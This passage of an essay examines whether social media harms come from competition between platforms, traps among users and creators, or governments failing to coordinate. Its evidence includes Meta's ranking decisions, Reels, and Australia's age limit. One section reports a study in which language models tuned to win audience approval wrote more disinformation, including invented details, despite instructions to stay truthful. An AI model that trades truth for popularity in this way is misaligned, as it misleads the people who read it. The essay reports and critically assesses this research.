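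Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then the company knew about the harm and had a remedy that had worked in tests. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg's concern was engagement, and they quote nothing from the meeting about a competitor.

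Even a monopolist paid by advertisers would want engagement, so a company's pursuit of engagement does not show that rivalry forced its decisions. A defender could argue that engagement matters only because users can go elsewhere, but that argument would excuse any profitable decision unless the company can identify the users it would have lost and the rival that would have gained them.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook, on its own, removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking in the News Feed, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook did not need an agreement with its rivals to reach that view, and it could have acted on it earlier.

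### The spread of short video

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. Its main feed, the For You page, picks videos based on what each person seems to enjoy, regardless of whom they follow. Users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on this feed.

Meta noticed early that it was losing users' time to TikTok. According to figures from the antitrust case, the company estimated in 2019, before most Americans had heard much about TikTok, that the app accounted for almost a quarter of the user time Instagram had lost over the previous year. In 2020 Meta's board learned that use of the company's apps was 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok, and that the company expected TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. By 2021 Meta thought that people who had installed TikTok were using Facebook 17–26% less as a result.

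Meta responded with Reels, a feed of short recommended videos, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought its own version, Shorts, to the United States in 2021. TikTok later told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". In this case a rival moved first, the established companies lost users' time, and they then copied the rival, as the race account predicts.

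Meta tested the effect of Reels by withholding it from some Instagram users. Those who had it spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that nothing else he had seen changed the time people spent by nearly as much. Facebook also tested showing some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on the app hardly changed in either group. By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends.

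The court took this as evidence that Meta was giving people what they wanted, even though users said in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends. Antitrust judges have good reason to prefer behaviour to surveys, because they need to know where customers would go. But time spent is weak evidence of what serves people's interests. Allcott and colleagues found in experiments that a substantial part of social media use comes from failures of self-control, so some of the extra 48% may be time that people wish they had spent on something else. Some users disliked the new direction enough that their outcry forced Instagram to undo part of it, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

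Taken together with the 2018 change, this is the best evidence for the race account. In 2018 Facebook told the public that passive viewing was bad for people, and an employee in an internal training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video. The company reduced time on its app partly for that reason. Within three years it had reversed course, with TikTok the obvious reason, and was filling the same app with videos from strangers. By 2025 Americans spent most of their time on Facebook watching video.

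Rivalry probably wasn't the only reason Meta built Reels. The court also lists faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation software, and the decline in public posting, which left Facebook and Instagram with fewer friends' posts to show. The YouTube outage had already helped persuade executives to invest billions in video. Meta might well have built something like Reels anyway, though more slowly.

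It is also unclear whether Meta regrets the result of this competition. Reels cost about $4 billion in 2024, and because Meta shows fewer advertisements in Reels than elsewhere, TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Those losses look like Case 1, the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would earn more if both held back. But the court also found that Meta's projected rate of return had risen as its apps grew more like TikTok, which fits Case 2, where the companies are content with the outcome. Meta would surely have liked TikTok to disappear, but that does not mean it wanted an agreement barring every company, including Meta, from offering such a feed.

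### Where users went when an app disappeared

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC claimed that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a separate market for keeping up with friends, where their only competitors were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The court rejected this argument in 2025. It found that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta's apps for users' time, and that Meta has no monopoly when they are included.

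The ruling relied heavily on episodes in which people lost access to an app. India banned TikTok in 2020. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared Indians' use of Facebook and Instagram with a weighted average of use in other countries, weighted to match India's earlier pattern. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while use in the comparison group had not changed. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150%, against about 25% in the comparison group. Instagram launched Reels in the same year, which may explain some of its growth if Indians got the feature sooner than people in the other countries.

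In January 2025, with a ban about to take effect, TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day. Americans spent the largest share of the freed time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube. Compared with earlier weekends, they spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram, depending on the measurement, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook. Teenagers' time on Instagram doubled.

Users also move from Meta's apps to rivals. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second. List also ran an experiment with 6,000 people, some of whom he paid $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. After allowing for how much people already used each app, he found that the freed time went disproportionately to TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and either Facebook or Instagram, whichever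 he was not paying them to avoid. Hardly any other app gained a disproportionate share.

Meta had an interest in this evidence, because it won the case by showing that it had strong rivals. But the agency offered no measurements of its own, and YouTube, which tracked TikTok's January 2025 shutdown, also found that people who tried to open TikTok turned first to Facebook and Instagram.

These episodes confirm a premise of the race account, that one company's loss is largely its rivals' gain. Ichihashi and Kim's result depends on this business stealing. The episodes also suggest that one company's restraint may do little for users, because even when a platform shut down completely, people spent much of the time they saved on nearly identical feeds.

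However, the court decided only what market Meta competes in now, and said that apps for keeping up with friends might have been a separate market as recently as 2020. Its findings therefore explain the pressure on Meta after TikTok took off, but do not establish that Facebook was under similar pressure when it changed its ranking in 2018.

### What it costs to hold back alone

A company that wanted to be less harmful than its rivals could start by showing people less abuse. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested how this would affect its business. According to one researcher's summary in ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), the team asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension that tracked what they saw. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic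 posts, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile ones, from a randomly chosen group.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and that their own posts were less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention by arousing curiosity, whether or not they leave the reader better off. The researchers conclude that platforms must trade off reducing toxicity against increasing engagement. In a companion paper, *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski argue, as Ichihashi and Kim do, that advertising gives platforms the incentive to choose engagement.

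Other forms of restraint have cost companies less, and some have paid for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected examples for a one-day workshop attended by 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. In one, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. In another, Facebook instead removed restraints, switching off many of its quality checks for a random group of users. The most important of these checks were against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements.

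Researchers outside the companies have also run longer trials. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. Some participants kept the normal ranking, while the others received one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts both Republicans and Democrats would value, or one that added news from reliable sources. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a much blunter intervention that replaced personalised recommendations with randomly chosen posts.

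| Change to the feed | Effect on use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but above the comparison group after three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook switches off quality checks | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month, but overall activity down after two years | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Five alternative rankings on desktop computers, averaged over all five | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 | Stray and colleagues |
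| Instagram shows posts largely in order of time (2020) | Time down 10% over three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook shows posts largely in order of time (2020) | Time down 20% over three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Random posts replace personalised ones, for active users of Hindi-language content | Time down 35% over one month | *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* |

Unlike narrow changes, which cost little, giving up personalised ranking is expensive and an inefficient way to reduce harm. In the Hindi-language experiment, users who had been seeing the fewest toxic posts saw slightly more of them once the feed was random, and toxic posts fell by only 2.5 per user for each rupee of advertising revenue lost.

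The results of the YouTube and Facebook tests also reversed over time. YouTube's decision looked like a loss at three weeks and a gain at three months. In Facebook's test, the group without quality checks was more active after a month but less active after two years. Facebook's experience with notifications followed the same pattern. So did YouTube's switch towards watch time in 2012, when clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back.

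Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for only one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company that judged every change this way would keep rejecting restraint that was in its own long-term interest, even if it had no rivals and wished its users well. Some harmful design may therefore come from relying on short tests.

These successes are limited evidence. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a book, and companies are more likely to publicise restraint when it benefits them. Clickbait is also an easy case, since people who click on it tend to be disappointed. By contrast, Facebook lost visits when it demoted posts that were "bad for the world".

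The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues suggests that companies would lose little by changing their rankings, but the benefits were also small. The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties and had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. If a company made the same change everywhere, the benefits might be larger because creators would have a reason to adapt, but the company's losses could also be larger.

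### How much room a large company has

Meta can withstand losing a few percent of its users' time, and it already accepts such losses when it gets something in return. In a long-running experiment, Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent 7% more time on the app, so Meta gives up roughly that much time to sell advertising. It also accepted an expensive move to Reels. Meta earned $161 billion from advertising in 2024, so it could survive the 0.5% dip that YouTube saw from demoting trashy videos, even if the loss were permanent.

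People inside these companies see such numbers differently. Mosseri told the court that "we fight for basis points, .01 percent wins". A team that counts a 0.01% gain as a success will treat a 0.5% loss as a disaster. Competition may have produced that attitude, but it is a policy on what to reward, which management could change without putting the company at risk.

Zuckerberg's refusal to extend the downstream MSI change therefore looks like a choice. He ruled out any material loss on the company's preferred measure, a much stricter condition than staying in business. The test with friends' posts also suggests that Meta had a choice. If it still believed, as it said in 2018, that content from friends is better for people, it could have shown users up to 20% more of it while barely reducing the time they spent, at least while there were enough such posts.

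The race account does explain well why Meta added short recommended video to Instagram, even if Meta later came to like the result. TikTok was already drawing young people away, and without Reels, Instagram would have missed out on the extra time people spent in the app. Meta had little room to refuse alone, and most of the users it lost would have found the same kind of feed elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether rivalry keeps companies from reducing toxic posts. Six weeks is too short to show whether people who see fewer of them would eventually use the platforms more, as Facebook's users did when it kept its checks against clickbait. If the drop in use lasts, the answer also depends on where people spend that time instead. If they move to a rival that shows more toxic posts, a rule binding every company could prevent the loss. If they spend less time on social media overall, every company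 would lose by showing fewer toxic posts, and none would want the rule.

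## Are users and creators trapped by one another?

Users and creators, like companies, may be unable to escape a harmful situation by acting alone. A student who deletes Instagram while her friends stay on it misses their news, and a creator who ignores what draws an audience loses views to creators who don't. Both problems could arise even on a platform with no rivals.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

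Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would demand to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method misleads when a product makes life worse for people who don't use it. Someone may demand a lot of money to give up TikTok because she would hate to be the only one without it, and still wish nobody had it. A product is a collective trap when many of its users are in this position.

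The researchers questioned more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram. Students considered deactivating their accounts for four weeks in three situations:

- Everyone else keeps using the platform as usual.
- The researchers also offer the other participating students at the same university money to deactivate.
- All participating students at the university deactivate, including the one who is answering.

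Students stated the smallest payment they would accept when deciding only for themselves. When deciding for everybody, they could either demand a payment or give up money to make the shutdown happen.

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that some of them would later get a real offer of a random size. If a student had asked for $40 and the offer was $50, she would be paid $50 and have to deactivate her account. If the offer was $30, nothing would change. Exaggerating could only make her miss a deal she wanted, and asking for too little could commit her to one she didn't want.

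Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief that draws on the published article, give these averages for four weeks of access:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a user if others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Value to a user if other participants also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Value to a user of the whole campus having it | −$24 | −$6 |
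| The same, with non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 reflects a network effect, in which a product is worth more to each user when more people use it. But a network effect alone cannot explain why users would pay to shut the platform down. About 90% of users put a positive value on their own account while others stayed, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on their campus having the platform. These percentages imply that at least half of TikTok users and about a third of Instagram users gave both answers.

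These answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24. She would demand $55 to leave by herself, so being left out must be worth −$79 to her. She uses TikTok because being left out would be worse, although she would prefer a campus without it. By the same calculation, being left out of Instagram is worth −$53 to the average user.

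The researchers also asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out on what other people share. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave it as their main reason.

This affects how to read earlier estimates of what people gain from social media, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. According to an early draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), previous studies either took other people's use as given or assumed that it did no harm to non-users. If being left out is as unpleasant as these students' answers imply, part of the measured benefit is only relief from a problem the platform created. That relief may also help explain why people value their accounts highly even though Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health.

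### How a trap forms

A trap can start with a product that some people really like. Suppose that 20 of the 100 students on a campus love a new app and get $30 of enjoyment from it. The other 80 would lose $15 by using it, because they would rather do something else with their time. Anyone who stays off the app loses 50 cents for each student who is on it, through missed jokes and invitations. (All these numbers are invented.)

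While only the 20 enthusiasts use the app, the others stay off, because staying off costs them $10 each and joining would cost them $15. But if a passing fashion brings the number of users above 30, staying off costs more than $15, so everyone joins. Each of the 80 reluctant users would then demand about $35 to leave on her own, because leaving would increase her loss from $15 to about $50. She would also pay $15 for the app to disappear. The enthusiasts gain $600 in total, and the others lose $1,200.

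This campus has two stable outcomes, one with 20 users and one with 100, so the 80 reluctant users need only agree to leave together. If each still wanted the app after the others had left, they would instead face a prisoner's dilemma, and each would be tempted to return.

In the study's entry in a public registry of experiments, Bursztyn (2025) makes the same distinction. The entry classes a student as being in a prisoner's dilemma if she wants her account whether others stay or leave, but would prefer everyone to go without. About 70% of users still valued their accounts when other participants also had an offer to leave. Since 60% of TikTok users wanted the joint shutdown, at least 30% must have wanted both the shutdown and their own account.

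People might therefore break a promise to quit, which is an argument for rules that remove a whole group at once, as minimum-age laws try to do. However, the question about a smaller network was an imperfect test of this, because some students would have turned the offer down and friends at other universities would have stayed. A student who left could still expect to miss things. She might be less tempted to return if nearly everyone she knew had gone.

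### How far to trust the result

Students had reason to doubt that the campus-wide shutdown would happen. In the 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues say they promised to carry it out at a university only if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. The registry entry describes the design as a "hypothetical-valuation survey" and mentions a lottery only for individual deactivations. The study therefore records what students said they would want. No one has measured how they would feel after a month without TikTok on campus.

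A student who thinks a shutdown is unlikely can express disapproval of TikTok with little risk of losing it. The researchers reply that students who thought a shutdown more likely valued the platform's existence even less. This is reassuring, but people who dislike a platform may also be more willing to believe that others will leave it. The results could also understate how much students would want a complete shutdown, since a real one would have missed some users.

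The researchers also asked students the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students valued these apps positively even when asked about everyone losing them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. The wording of the questions therefore does not automatically produce negative answers. General hostility to technology companies is also unlikely to explain the negative answers about social media, since Google and Apple make the most popular navigation apps.

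Lack of self-control does not easily explain the results either, although Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of social media use to it. A student who only wanted help quitting would have had little reason to demand $55 to quit alone. But some people may find it easier to break a habit when their friends do too, and the study does not separate this effect from fear of missing out.

The share of users who count as trapped depends on whether they are asked about a four-week break or about abolishing the platform. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on their campus having it for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the order reversed, with 46% giving a negative value and 57% preferring a world without it. Still, Bursztyn and colleagues report that individual students' answers to the two questions were strongly correlated.

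The Instagram figure is also less certain. The researchers planned for 1,000 responses about TikTok but about 250 about Instagram, and the users' average of −$6 is close to zero. Both estimates have moved towards zero since the 2023 version, in which they were −$28 for TikTok and −$10 for Instagram.

All participants were college students aged 18 or over, who live close together and use social media heavily. Their fear of being left out may be stronger than that of older adults, and the study provides no direct evidence about children. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers to encourage groups to spend time off social media together. They disclose this, but it gives them a commercial interest in the idea that people want to quit as a group.

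The evidence is good enough to reject the simple argument that people must be better off with a platform because they choose to use it, but we can't yet use it to estimate the monetary value of the harm to the wider population.

### Creators who all chase the majority

Creators affect one another because they share an audience. Researchers model this with games in which each creator chooses what to make, the ranking algorithm shows each user the posts that suit them best, and creators earn more when more people view or enjoy their work. An outcome is stable if no creator can gain by being the only one to change what they make.

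They measure the damage with the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total welfare divided by the welfare in the worst stable outcome. A value of 1 means that self-interested choices do no damage, while a value of 2 means that they can destroy half of the possible welfare.

Suppose a platform has ten creators and 20 users. Eleven users want sports, and the other nine each want a different niche topic, such as beekeeping or chess. Each user watches one post and gets one unit of benefit if the post is on their topic. Creators who make the same kind of post share its viewers equally.

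| What the creators do | Views per sports creator | Views per niche creator | Users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten make sports | 1.1 | None exist | 11 |
| One makes sports, nine take a niche each | 11 | 1 | 20 |

When all ten make sports, a creator who moves to beekeeping goes from 1.1 views to 1, so nobody moves. The better arrangement is unstable because any niche creator could switch to sports and get 5.5 views. The only stable outcome is for everyone to serve the majority. The price of anarchy is 20/11, or about 1.8.

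This is a small version of the "Trend v. Niche" game in Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*. They prove that crowding into the majority topic is the only stable outcome under any payment scheme in which posts that suit users better earn at least as much as posts that suit them less, and total payments never fall when a creator's post becomes a better match. By their account, most platforms' payment schemes meet both conditions.

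In large versions of the game, welfare in a stable outcome is at most K/(K+1) of the best possible, where K is the number of recommended posts that users pay attention to. Half of the possible welfare can be lost if users look only at the top post, but the loss can be as little as a sixth if they look at five and value them equally.

The loss is smaller partly because the measure adds everyone's welfare together. In the example with ten creators, suppose each user watches five posts instead of one. If all ten creators make sports posts, the beekeeper and the chess player still get nothing, but the sports fans get 55 units of benefit in total. The best possible total is 60, so the price of anarchy is only 1.09.

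### When competition among creators does little damage

Results in this field depend heavily on researchers' assumptions. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) studied a ranking method designed to treat creators fairly and found no upper limit on the price of anarchy. Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) found that the price of anarchy could reach 2 when each user sees only the closest match.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, reach a much milder conclusion for an algorithm that shows each user the K most relevant posts. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 1 plus an amount proportional to 1/log K, so the maximum loss falls slowly as the list gets longer. Going from 10 posts to 100 roughly halves the maximum loss, and halving it again requires a list of 10,000.

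The proof requires users to have more than one post to choose from and to choose with some randomness, as people do when their mood varies. It also requires creators' rewards to depend on how much users get out of a post rather than how many people see it. In the model, creators' total earnings then equal users' total benefit, which brings the two sides' interests closer together. The result holds even if creators learn by trial and error and never settle on one strategy, provided that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always made the single best type of post.

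This result doesn't conflict with the one about niche topics, because one sets a maximum on the loss and the other describes a case with a minimum. Both allow serious losses when people look at only one or two posts and small losses when they look at many.

Creators may also come to make different types of content without any help. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose both the type and the quality of what they make. Whether they specialise depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. In an example with two users who have entirely different tastes, creators can all settle on the same blend if doubling quality multiplies the cost by four or less. If costs rise faster, pleasing both users becomes too expensive, and creators specialise. They earn a profit when they specialise, but when they all make the same type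 of content, competition eliminates their profits.

These models mostly leave out outrage and falsehood. Yao and colleagues assume that the algorithm can correctly predict how well each post will satisfy each user, and they treat engagement as a measure of that satisfaction. Critics of social media dispute that engagement measures satisfaction. When Polish political parties turned more negative to suit Facebook's 2018 formula, the problem was that posts could win engagement and still leave people worse off. A low price of anarchy in a model without such posts is little evidence that real platforms avoid this harm.

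### What happens to truth when models compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether tuning a writer to win an audience makes it less truthful. The writers were two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competitions that push everyone to sacrifice things they value.)

For the social media test, each model wrote pairs of posts about real news articles. A separate language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared the two posts and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained each model to produce more posts like the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had each trained model compete against its untrained version on articles it had not seen, and used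 another language model to check the posts for false claims and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

| Writer | Contests won against the untrained version | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 55.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 57.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama, untrained | | 7.8% | 1.0% |
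| Llama, trained on winners | 52.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 52.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a large relative change, but over 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so becoming more popular does not always require more disinformation.

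El and Zou ran similar tests with sales pitches and election messages. Harmful content increased in nine of their ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the election test, the share of Llama's messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, one article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. The simulated audience saw only the posts, not the article, so a vivid made-up detail could win votes with no risk of being caught. Real audiences often can't check what they read either, but some readers do, so making things up is riskier for a creator with a reputation to protect than it was for the models.

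El and Zou checked their results with people only for sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They did not show that real social media users would prefer the less truthful posts. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

Despite the title, the experiment is also better evidence about pleasing an audience than about competition. Training compared two drafts by the same model and kept the more popular one, which a creator without rivals could also do. Rivalry would matter if an honest creator lost so many viewers to dishonest ones that she had to copy them or give up. A win rate of 57.5% against an honest version suggests some such pressure, but a ranking algorithm could make it much stronger by showing the winners to far more people.

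### What a company can gain from these traps

Neither kind of trap requires a race between companies, and the users' trap does not require a ranking algorithm either. In a survey about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex, included in the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought such goods for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands.

More companies would not necessarily free anyone, since several platforms could each make outsiders feel left out. Bursztyn and colleagues say it is not obvious that a more fragmented market would help. They also point out that breaking up a large platform may harm users less than economists usually assume, because part of its size comes from pressure to join.

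A company can profit from that pressure by attracting users not only with a better product but also by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X does not show them full threads. They suggest that notifications and ranking algorithms could also favour whatever people would most regret missing. It is not known how much these features add to that pressure, and a company might have other reasons for them, such as collecting more data from people who sign up.

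With creators, a company's interests are more mixed. Neglected users may leave, so it has some reason to discourage creators from all chasing the majority. The company could do this alone, because it writes the rules for paying creators. Yao and colleagues propose paying creators according to how much better their posts suit a user than the posts ranked below them. In the example with ten creators, those who all made sports posts would earn nothing, because their posts would be equally good, but any of them could earn 1 by moving to an empty niche. Once the creators had spread out, a niche creator who switched to sports would earn nothing, so the best arrangement would be stable.

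Yao and colleagues prove that in Trend v. Niche games, such a scheme makes every stable outcome the best one. In more general settings, they prove only that the best outcome is one of the stable ones. Their tests use simulated creators. The scheme could also be hard to sustain, because popular creators might move to a rival platform that paid them more for serving the majority.

A company has much less reason to free its users from their trap, because fear of missing out brings them back. If it designed features to make non-users feel left out, it would be acting as an agent, even though the pressure came from users. Bursztyn and colleagues identify features that could have this effect, but their study does not show why companies chose them.

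## Have governments failed to coordinate?

A law could free users from a trap like this, because it binds everyone at once. One explanation for why few such laws exist is that governments are trapped too. On this view, each government would prefer strict rules everywhere to lenient rules everywhere, but would rather stay lenient than be strict alone.

Platform rules apply based on where users are, so a company can't escape them by moving its offices. If it moved its Australian staff to Singapore, it would still have to obey Australian law on Australian accounts. This weakens the risk that a strict government would lose the companies' offices, jobs and taxes to a lenient one. The more serious danger is punishment by another country, in practice the United States, where most of the largest companies are based.

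Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten governments are each considering a rule worth 3 to their citizens. The United States objects, and its tariffs would cost any country it targets 5. Tariffs also hurt American buyers, so the United States will punish at most two countries. A government that acts alone would be punished and end up with 3 − 5 = −2. If all ten act, each has a one-in-five chance of being punished and can expect 3 − 1 = 2. No government wants to act first, although all ten could expect to gain by acting together. Four would be enough, since the expected cost of tariffs to each would then be 2.5, less than the 3 the rule is worth.

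If a coordination failure is holding governments back, we would expect some to drop rules they wanted after a threat, countries that act alone to suffer for it, and others to join quickly once a few have acted. Inaction alone is weak evidence of coordination failure. A government may hold back because companies have lobbied it, because its constitution protects speech, or because it doubts that the harms are real, and these reasons could stop it even if every other government acted.

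### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted first on age limits. The idea came from Peter Malinauskas, premier of South Australia, a state of under 2 million people. The national government soon adopted it with support from both main parties, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It has told companies that asking users to state their age is not enough. Children and parents face no penalties. Companies face penalties of up to A$109.2 million for serious breaches, according to Safe on Social's *We Banned Social Media From Our Children* (2026), a press release from an online safety business.

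Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out* (2026) reports that companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days. Surveys show a smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
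|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents with concerns who feel pressure to allow what others allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
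| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership partly because people can watch some platforms without logging in, or through someone else's account. The survey had no comparison group that wasn't covered by the law, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as the time of year. The children were also a few months older the second time, which would normally increase account ownership, so the law's effect may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

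An independent study by University of Newcastle researchers was less encouraging. It followed 408 people aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. The researchers found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect.

Australia's main problem was getting companies to comply within its borders. Other countries' leniency did not cause the weak result, so it does not support the view that a country acting alone achieves little. When the eSafety Commissioner asked children why they still had accounts, the most common answer, from 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The platform had estimated their age wrongly, according to 18.2%, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used a virtual private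 network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. In September 2026, Australia's parliament passed tougher enforcement laws.

Other governments have started to follow. Khaama Press, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the United Kingdom has announced plans for restrictions on under-16s, and that France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15. The French government was willing to act, but a domestic court stopped it. Australia's law also faces a domestic challenge. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that opponents have asked the High Court to rule that the law violates the right to political communication.

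### Haidt's case for a common age limit

In *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt argues that families face a collective action problem. Parents may want to keep a 13-year-old off Instagram but fear that she will be left out if her classmates use it. When they give in, they increase the pressure on other parents. Haidt proposes a common rule of no social media before 16, because a child without an account misses much less if none of her classmates have one.

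The Australian survey offers some support. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to conform. That pressure fell most clearly among parents of children aged 10 to 12, many of whom had presumably not started using social media. This fits one of the law's aims, which Malinauskas described to CBS News as stopping children before they got hooked.

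But even before the law, the pressure was weaker than Haidt's argument suggests. Fewer than half of children thought those without social media were missing out, and fewer than a quarter of parents said they had concerns but felt pressure to conform. Some parents may not like to admit that they give in to others, but these answers suggest that many families allow social media for other reasons.

The survey also asked only parents, not children, whether they supported the law, and about two-thirds backed it at least somewhat. Bursztyn and colleagues, by contrast, studied college students, who often wanted their own campus to be without TikTok. Australian parents who want their children off TikTok may be trapped by one another's choices, but that does not mean the children are trapped, because many of them may like using it.

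Malinauskas accepts that children will find ways around the law, but argues that they will still use social media less than they would without a "community standard". Whether the law works depends on how many leave. In the earlier example of a campus with 100 users, the reluctant students were content to stay off the app only if it had fewer than 30 users. A law that removed 20 users would leave 80, so those who left would want to return. A partly enforced age limit could therefore have little effect for years and then work quickly once few enough users remained, or it might never reduce the number that far.

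Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. In an October article, danah boyd of Cornell University and two researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, Michal Luria and Aliya Bhatia, warned that tougher age checks could make more people hand over identity documents and push young users towards less moderated parts of the internet. According to Khaama Press, they would rather governments tackle addictive design and data collection. Kirra Pendergast, the founder of Safe on Social, replied that Australia's official trial found ways to check age that protect privacy. She advised that trial and works in the industry, so she is not neutral.

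A common limit helps a child whose friends go to her school, because they can all meet or call one another instead, but it helps much less when a teenager's only close friends live elsewhere. Graham Stanton, who directs a Christian youth ministry centre in Melbourne, supports the law but warned that it could leave some teenagers more isolated if nothing replaced what they lost.

In the eSafety survey, 65.4% of children said the law had not affected them. A small proportion of the others found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while some reported better relationships or less pressure to be online. Insights reports that daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Many children therefore had another way to reach their friends. An average across 803 children could easily miss serious harm to a few. The regulator plans to study children in remote areas, children with disabilities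 and LGBTIQ+ children separately when it has larger samples.

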